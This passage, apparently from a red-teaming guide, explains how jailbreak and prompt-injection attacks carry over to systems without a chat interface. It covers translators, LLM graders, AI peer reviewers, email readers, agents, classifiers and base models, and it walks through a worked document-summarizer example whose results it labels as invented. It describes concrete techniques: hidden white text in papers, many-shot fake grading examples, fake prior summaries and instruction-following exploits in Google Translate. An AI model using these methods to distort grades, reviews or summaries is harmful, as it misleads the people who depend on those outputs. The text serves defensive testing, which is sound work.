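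Xu and colleagues found that the successful strategies also varied with the attack goal. On Vicuna 7B in particular, the most common successful strategies differed between categories of harmful request. Some strategies worked widely, and misrepresentation was the most common successful strategy on most of the models, accounting for 58.7 per cent of the effective strategies on GPT-4. But these figures don't account for how often each strategy was tried. RedAgent tends to reuse strategies that have worked before, so a few early successes could make a strategy look like a model's special weakness. The results are a good reason to record attack goals and types together, but they are weak evidence about which strategy works best for each goal.

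How much of a model's old profile remains after an update probably depends on what the developer changed. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, which compared pairs of models on 91 attack templates, the best template for one model was also the best for the other in 67 per cent of pairs when only the order of later training differed. With a new pretraining run, the figure fell to 27 per cent. Real updates usually change the training data as well as its order, so they may alter the profile more than reordering did, even when the pretrained model stays the same.

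The exact ranking of the attacks changed more between models than their general effectiveness did. Chang and colleagues took the most effective 10 per cent of prompts on one model and tried them on another from a new pretraining run on the same data. The prompts succeeded only about 7 per cent less often, in relative terms. A team testing a closely related model can therefore sensibly start with prompts that worked before, as long as it uses a broad selection and doesn't rely on the previous best one. The drop could be much larger between models from different companies, because their safety training also differs.

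Resistance can persist across versions too. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models that did best on their leaderboard. Grok improved only in biology between versions 4.3 and 4.5. A developer's record helps predict roughly how hard its next model will be to break, but it doesn't help testers decide which attacks to leave out.

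When the shop replaces its model, the red team should therefore use the old profile to decide what to try first, then repeat the whole survey with at least a few attempts at each type. It should include encodings that the old model couldn't read, because the new one may understand them. If only the filter has changed, the team can concentrate on attacks that the old filter blocked or missed. It also needs to record the model's version, its settings, the system prompt and the state of each filter with every result, so that it's clear later which system the profile describes.

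## When conversational attacks apply to systems that are not conversational

Many systems that use language models have no chat window. The shop might run one model that translates reviews, another that sorts email and a third that summarizes suppliers' documents. A red team with two weeks of results from the chat assistant will want to know which of its attacks are worth trying on these systems. The team can't rule out an attack just because a system has no chat window, since a translation box and a chatbot can use the same kind of model.

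### The interface and the model behind it

Two features of a system matter here: whether people use it by chatting, and whether it contains an instruction-following model, meaning a language model trained to carry out requests written in text.

| | Instruction-following model | No instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | A chatbot, such as the shop's assistant | A phone assistant that compares callers' words with a list of commands |
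| No chat interface | A translation service built on a chat model | A spam filter that scores emails by the words they contain |

Conversational attacks mainly apply to systems that interpret what a user says. A caller can falsely tell a phone assistant that she is the owner's colleague, but if the program only checks her words against a list, the lie has no effect. The testing tool garak can still run on such a program. Derczynski and colleagues say that a dialogue system under test "need not use a language model at all", although the tool works best when there is one somewhere in the system. A report with no role-play failures would look the same for the phone assistant as for a well-defended chatbot, even though only the chatbot had resisted the attacks.

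Google Translate has versions in both cells of the bottom row. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved the service to its Gemini models in December 2025. Two months later, users found that it sometimes answered a question instead of translating it. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that this happened only in the new Advanced mode and that switching to Classic mode prevented it. Users type into a translation box in both modes, so the difference doesn't come from the interface.

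### Five conditions

A conversational attack can carry over to a system without a chat interface if:

1. text that the attacker controls reaches the model
2. the model follows instructions in that text
3. the attack needs no reply, or the attacker can write the whole exchange into one input
4. the result reaches the attacker or harms someone
5. a policy forbids the result

A children's story website met all five. An interviewee of Inie and colleagues described the site, which wrote a story on request, then generated prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion and put the pictures on the page. He explained prompt injection to some acquaintances, who got the site to show pictures of people being beheaded. A single story request was apparently enough. Even if the site's policy never mentioned beheadings, a ban on them is easy to infer. The account is second-hand and doesn't include the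 number of attempts.

The fourth condition depends on who sees the result. The same interviewee saw little harm in a private chatbot being rude to the person who provoked it, but he objected to people tricking social media bots into insulting others. Leaking a secret, such as the shop's discount code, does harm even if only the attacker sees it.

The first three conditions depend on the attack type as well as the system.

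| Attack type | Does the text reach the model? | Does the model act on it? | Does it need a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Usually, since it is ordinary text | Only if the model can leave its task to take on a role | No |
| Persuasion | Usually, and it may look like normal content | Only if the model has a judgement to make, such as a score | No |
| Escalation | Only in part, if the system shortens long inputs | Only if the model treats an invented exchange as a real one | Yes, unless the attacker writes the exchange in advance |
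| Encoding | Only if the software preserves the characters | Only if the model decodes the text and treats it as an instruction | No |

Persuasion fits the second condition only loosely, because a supplier's flattering description of its own product contains no instruction but may still influence a summary. Encoding can also fail the fourth condition. A customer can decode an answer in Morse code, but a model that outputs only a grade from 1 to 10 cannot give one. The fifth condition depends on the attack goal and is the same for all four types.

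### Machine translation

Translation makes the second condition easy to test, because a system that follows an instruction in the text produces something other than a translation. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested the systems in an annual translation competition. They took questions from a standard test set and added text meant to make the system answer each question instead of translating it. They used GPT-4o mini to classify each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the share classified as answers.

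| System | No attack | Direct instruction to answer | A finished translation, then a new task | The same, formatted as data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose LLMs | 6% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| LLMs with further training for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% | 10% |
| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% | 32% | 6% |
| Other systems | 6% | 22% | 30% | 13% |

The column without an attack shows roughly how often the judge mistook an ordinary translation for an answer. Allowing for those errors, a direct instruction worked far more often on general-purpose models than on commercial services. But the difference nearly disappeared when the input imitated a completed translation job and then added a new task. A tester who tried only the direct instruction would have thought the commercial services were much safer than they were.

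The "other" row is harder to interpret. It includes systems designed only for translation, which shouldn't be able to answer questions, and some whose design the researchers didn't know. Many of these systems translated badly. Even without an attack, the judge accepted only 62 per cent of their outputs as translations, so it may have counted some garbled ones as answers. The researchers also found that data formatting often made the systems produce neither a translation nor an answer, so the low figures in the last column don't show better resistance.

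All of these systems date from 2024, before Google Translate moved to Gemini. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's tests on one day in February 2026. The service answered questions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French when the tester put an English instruction below them. For one of the questions, the attack worked about half the time. It failed when the tester translated from English, wrote the instruction in another language, put it on the same line as the question, or reworded it.

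Some readers of the post reproduced the result, but others couldn't, particularly on phones. Google may have been serving different models to different people. The test therefore can't establish a success rate for Google Translate, but it shows how narrow an attack can be, since a red team that began with a reworded instruction would have found nothing.

Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on the policy. A service that replies "4" to a sum in Chinese makes a harmless mistake, and Google excludes prompt injection from its AI bug bounty, according to the post. The Decoder describes a more serious case, in which a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator used the same technique to get instructions for making drugs and malware. That report relies on his posts on X, which do not show how many attempts he needed or whether the instructions were correct.

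In all these cases the attacker was also the user. If a web page contained the instruction, every visitor who translated the page might read text that its author never wrote. The tester on LessWrong raised this possibility but did not try document or website translation.

### Graders

An automated grader takes in a student's answer and returns a score, with no chat interface, and a student in an exam gets only one submission. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) adapts three kinds of attack to these limits. It tests them on five models acting as graders, using 30 questions in subjects such as chemistry and essay writing, with 100 real student answers to each.

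The first kind of attack used hand-written instructions to give full marks, including a role-play. In the second, another model wrote an instruction and tried to improve it based on how the scores on practice questions changed. The third put 32 invented grading examples before the student's answer, all giving full marks regardless of the quality of the work. This adapts many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a long series of examples of a model complying with requests it should refuse.

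On average, 56.9 per cent of attempts succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if the score rose at all, so this figure may include ordinary variation in grading. Adding warnings to the graders' instructions reduced the success of the hand-written attacks and the invented examples, but most success rates remained high.

| Grader, with a warning | Hand-written instruction | Instruction improved using scores | Invented examples |
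|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0% | 40.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 18.2% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 25.6% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9% | 20.1% | 72.7% |

Claude's low rates for the first two kinds of attack may just reflect variation in grading, because those attacks slightly lowered its scores on average. It was much weaker against invented examples. A red team would have missed this weakness if it had dropped every attack involving several exchanges because students submit only once.

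The attacks that relied on feedback were weakened most by the lack of a conversation. A chatbot's refusal often indicates why it refused, but a score of 3 out of 10 does not show why an attack failed. The researchers found that this left the attacking model with little to learn from.

The share of attacks the filters caught also depended on the type of attack. One filter, PIGuard, caught 94 per cent of the hand-written attacks and 78 per cent of the invented examples. Another caught 96 per cent of the hand-written attacks but only 3 per cent of the invented examples, which contain no command to override anything.

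*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), an earlier study, seems to contradict these results because its grader rejected over 90 per cent of adversarial answers, including attempts at persuasion. But the researchers had replaced each student's answer with the attack, leaving nothing that deserved credit. Li, Filippov and colleagues kept the answer and added the attack to it, which is a more sensible way to cheat.

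### Peer reviewers

Scientists have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, for instance as white text on a white page. Several groups have since measured whether this works, and their results vary widely. The conditions above explain much of the variation.

Attack text hidden in a document does not always reach the model. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested white and tiny text in a PDF. The text got through to ChatGPT and through two tools that extract text directly from the file, but not to Google's Gemini web service or through a tool that worked from an image of the page. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) hid text at the end of papers, but one review system cut long papers short and could lose that part, so the text had to be added directly to the model's input for the test.

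The best place for an attacker to put an instruction depends on how much of the paper the system reads. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that, with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, an instruction worked best at the end of the paper, where it raised 91 per cent of the scores that had been below 8. An instruction placed there would probably have no effect on a system that drops the end of long papers.

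In their main experiment, Li, Xiong and colleagues gave 898 machine-learning papers to 12 models, with and without a hidden instruction at the beginning. Among papers that scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, adding it raised about 74 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's scores (the paper's text gives 76) and between 7 and 13 per cent of GPT-5.4's, depending on the conference. These percentages cover different sets of papers. GPT-5.4 had scored nearly all the papers below 8, but Gemini had scored most of them 8 or higher, so Gemini's group was much smaller and may have contained different kinds of paper.

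The two studies got different results on GPT-5-mini. Li, Xiong and colleagues' instruction raised between 10 and 20 per cent of the model's low scores. In Keuper's study, the share of papers the model would accept rose from 54 to 100 per cent, so at least 46 per cent of all scores went up. Keuper wrote that the paper was very good and asked for high scores, instead of using the familiar command to ignore earlier instructions. He put this text directly before the paper in the model's input, where the model could have taken it for the user's opinion. The studies also used different papers and review instructions, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

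For an injection to work, the model also has to be able to follow the instruction. The injection hardly changed the acceptance rates of three models that Keuper tested, but these models were also bad at reviewing and often gave ratings that did not exist on the review form. He suggests that models which follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate.

In other tests, the score had little room to rise. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden prompt taken from real papers and found no clear effect, but the model gave the two test papers average scores of 8 and 8.3 without it. The reviewer's request can also matter. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that, in an informal test, hidden prompts changed nothing when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

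*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of attack types. It adapted 15 jailbreak strategies to peer review and tested them on 13 models, with papers scored out of 35. A strategy based on misspellings and odd symbols raised the average score by 13.95 points on Mistral Small, an open-weight model, and by 12.59 on Gemma 3 27B. Persuasion often lowered scores instead. Claims that other people admired the paper lowered the score by 4.07 points on Falcon 3 10B, and an invented expert endorsement lowered it by 3.95 on Gemma. GPT-5's scores barely changed under most of the strategies.

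Of the 200 documents used for the open-weight models, 30 were empty conference templates with no scientific content. Their scores had so much room to rise that they may inflate the averages. Scores from Tulu 3 8B rose by about 7.2 points under many different strategies, and the researchers suggest that the model had stopped judging the paper and was giving a fixed answer. Adding harmless text in the same place as the attacks would show whether the attacks caused the increases or any added text would have done so.

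### Images, speech and email

A system may contain several models, and an attack needs to suit the one that receives it. The story website had a language model that wrote prompts for an image generator, and the language model could follow an instruction hidden in a story request. An image generator without a language model in front of it treats its input as a description, so a sad story about why it should draw something forbidden is likely to produce a picture of someone looking sad. Rewording is a better choice than persuasion for such a system, because a text filter may not recognise an unusual description that the image generator can still draw.

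A speech recognition program that only turns speech into text will write down a spoken command without obeying it. But if another model summarizes the transcript, the speaker can get text to that model, and the attack should be designed for the summarizer. Some speech recognition systems may themselves use an instruction-following model. The red team can check for this by speaking a harmless instruction, such as a request to add an extra word at the end of the transcript.

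Almost anyone can send text to a model that reads email. On a help page for its Workspace products, Google warns that an attacker can share malicious content with a user, who then unknowingly refers to it in a request to Gemini. The attacker usually doesn't see the model's reply, so attacks that depend on gradually learning what the model will discuss are a poor fit. But an attacker can instruct the model to leave something out of a summary without needing to see the reply.

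### Agents and robots

An agent that reads web pages meets more of the conditions than a summarizer does, because it can act. The attacker doesn't need to see the agent's output if the agent has issued a refund or sent her a file. The file also serves as a kind of reply that she can use to plan another attempt. If the agent visits several of her pages, she can escalate gradually from one page to the next. Resistance varies widely between models. On Gray Swan's tracker, the attack success rate within 15 attempts ranges from 2.3 to 94.3 per cent.

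Inie and colleagues' interviews offer only a warning about robots. One interviewee said he could build a robot controlled by English-language prompts, and that prompting might then cause it to take someone's eye out. An attacker would need some way to get words to the language model, such as speaking to the robot or perhaps putting up a sign for its camera. The attack could do harm even if the robot never replied. However, a separate controller may sit between the language model and the motors and limit speed and force. In that case, the red team should test whether the robot actually makes the dangerous movement, because the model's agreement to make it does no harm by itself.

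### Classifiers

The shop could build its spam filter by asking an instruction-following model to label each email. This would move the filter to the left-hand column of the table, and an attacker could then write an email arguing that it was not spam. The attacker would still have very few goals to choose from. A model that can only output "spam" or "not spam" can't reveal a discount code or explain how to make a weapon, so most of the goals in a chatbot survey are irrelevant.

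The older kind of filter also has weaknesses, but they have little to do with conversation. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used an automated search to find short strings of words that pushed a model towards a chosen output when added to almost any input. The strings often made no sense to people. They worked on classifiers that were not trained to follow instructions, so the attack did not depend on persuasion.

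The same idea now applies to LLM judges. The 2026 survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes research in which short phrases developed on small models made larger models give higher scores, whatever the quality of the text. It also cites experiments in which attacks through a judge's system prompt outperformed attacks in the submitted text by an average of 15 percentage points. Few outsiders can edit that prompt, so a red team should not use the system-prompt results to estimate what a student or an author could do.

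### Base models

A base model is a language model trained to continue text, but not to follow instructions or refuse requests, so a jailbreak has no trained refusals to bypass. If someone enters a harmful question, the model may answer it, add more questions in the same style, or continue as if the question came from a novel.

Systems that are not conversational can still produce harmful output. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues collected sentence openings from web pages and had language models complete them. Even harmless openings sometimes led to toxic text. The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found in 2019 also made GPT-2, a base model, produce racist text when the surrounding passage had nothing to do with race. Derczynski and colleagues later built a garak probe from the RealToxicityPrompts openings most likely to have toxic continuations.

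For a base model, the red team should measure how often harmful text follows different kinds of opening. A role-play prompt may often lead to harmful text because it resembles the start of a violent story, and a plain first sentence from such a story might work just as well. The red team should therefore compare the two before reporting a jailbreak. Whether a violent continuation counts as a failure depends on the policy.

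A developer can make a base model behave like an assistant by putting sample conversations in its prompt, as Ganguli and colleagues did. If the samples include refusals, the model may refuse too, which gives a jailbreak something to overcome.

People also use the term "base model" loosely. The LessWrong post about Google Translate says that the attack reached a base model, but the model followed an instruction and described itself as a large language model trained by Google. Both behaviors suggest that it had training beyond pretraining. The tester may instead have found a model without the usual chatbot training.

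### What a failed chat attack shows

A red team that finds some chat attacks carry over to other systems can still wrongly treat every failed attack as evidence that the system is resistant. Suppose it tries 50 jailbreaks on the shop's document summarizer and all of them fail. The result applies only to those jailbreaks, delivered in that way. If the software removed the jailbreak text before the model received it, the test gives no information about the model.

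The team can check the other explanations before it concludes that the system resisted.

| Possible reason for the failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The text never reached the model | Put a harmless, distinctive phrase in the same place and inspect the model's input |
| The model does not follow instructions in documents | Use the same route for a harmless instruction |
| The attack needed a reply | Write the exchange into a single document |
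| The result had no room to change | Measure the result without an attack |
| The result was not a failure | Read the policy and change the attack goal |

If the summarizer follows the harmless instruction, instructions in documents can work. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may treat documents as data or that wording may have failed, as the reworded instruction did on Google Translate, so it is better to try several wordings.

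Some attacks that fail in chat also fail in other systems. If a model refuses in chat to explain how to make a weapon, whatever language or disguise the team tries, it may well refuse when writing a summary too, since the same training applies. But the team should confirm this with a few attempts, because safety training on chats may not cover requests inside documents, which would be another case of mismatched generalization.

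### Choosing attacks for a document summarizer

Suppose the shop's suppliers send their offers as PDFs. A program extracts the text, keeps the first 20 pages and passes them to a language model, which writes a half-page summary for the staff. Suppliers never see the summary. The owner requires every summary to mention any price rise, but a dishonest supplier wants the summary to leave one out.

The red team begins with its attacks on the chat assistant and sorts them by what this system allows.

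| Attack from the chat survey | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the discount code | Drop | The summarizer doesn't have the code, and the supplier would not see it |
| Asking for the answer in Morse | Drop | Staff would notice a summary in Morse |
| Encoding an instruction to the model | Adapt | It might get past an input filter, but it must produce a normal-looking summary |
| Role-play | Adapt | A pirate's summary would give the attack away, but another role might not |
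| Escalation using the model's replies | Adapt | The supplier gets no replies, so the document has to contain all the steps |
| Persuasion | Keep | An offer is supposed to persuade, so it will not look out of place |

The literature supports adapting escalation to these systems. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about detecting AI-written reviews, describes an earlier method that moves gradually from the document's topic to the attacker's instruction, making it seem less abrupt. It also cites research in which a single instruction in an uploaded document overrode the request to summarize it. An attacker could also adapt the invented examples that worked on graders by adding fake earlier summaries that never mention prices to the offer.

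The team then makes 40 attempts with each technique, using different offers that all contain a price rise. It also submits 40 offers without an attack, because a summarizer sometimes omits things by accident. These results are invented.

| Addition to the offer | Price rise missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 40 |
| Instruction in hidden text | 2 of 40 |
| Same instruction in visible text | 14 of 40 |
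| Encoded instruction | 3 of 40 |
| Role-play | 4 of 40 |
| Invented earlier summaries | 18 of 40 |
| Argument that the price rise is unimportant | 11 of 40 |

Hidden text has no effect, but the same instruction works when it is visible. The team checks the extracted text and finds that the extraction program removed the hidden part. The team stops testing hidden text for now and records why. If the owner installs different software, the team will need to test hidden text again.

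The encoded instruction and the role-play did barely better than no attack. Each was tried only 40 times, so they could still have a modest effect, but the team has stronger leads. The team first asks the model directly to decode the same text. If the model can't, encoding is a poor fit for now. If it decodes the text easily, the summarizer is probably treating the encoded instruction as part of the document.

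The policy requires every summary to mention a price rise, so leaving it out because the offer argues that it is unimportant is a failure, even though the argument contains no instruction and a person who read the offer might have done the same. A filter that looks for commands would not block the argument, because it is ordinary sales talk. The owner could have a separate program extract the old and new prices and add them to every summary, which would also help against the invented examples.

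The team spends its remaining time trying the invented summaries and the persuasive argument with new offers and new wordings. It keeps the dropped attacks on its list, with the reasons for dropping them. If the owner later lets suppliers ask questions about their summaries and get replies, the original escalation attacks will be worth trying. Attempts to extract secrets will be worth trying if the summarizer gains access to the shop's customer records.
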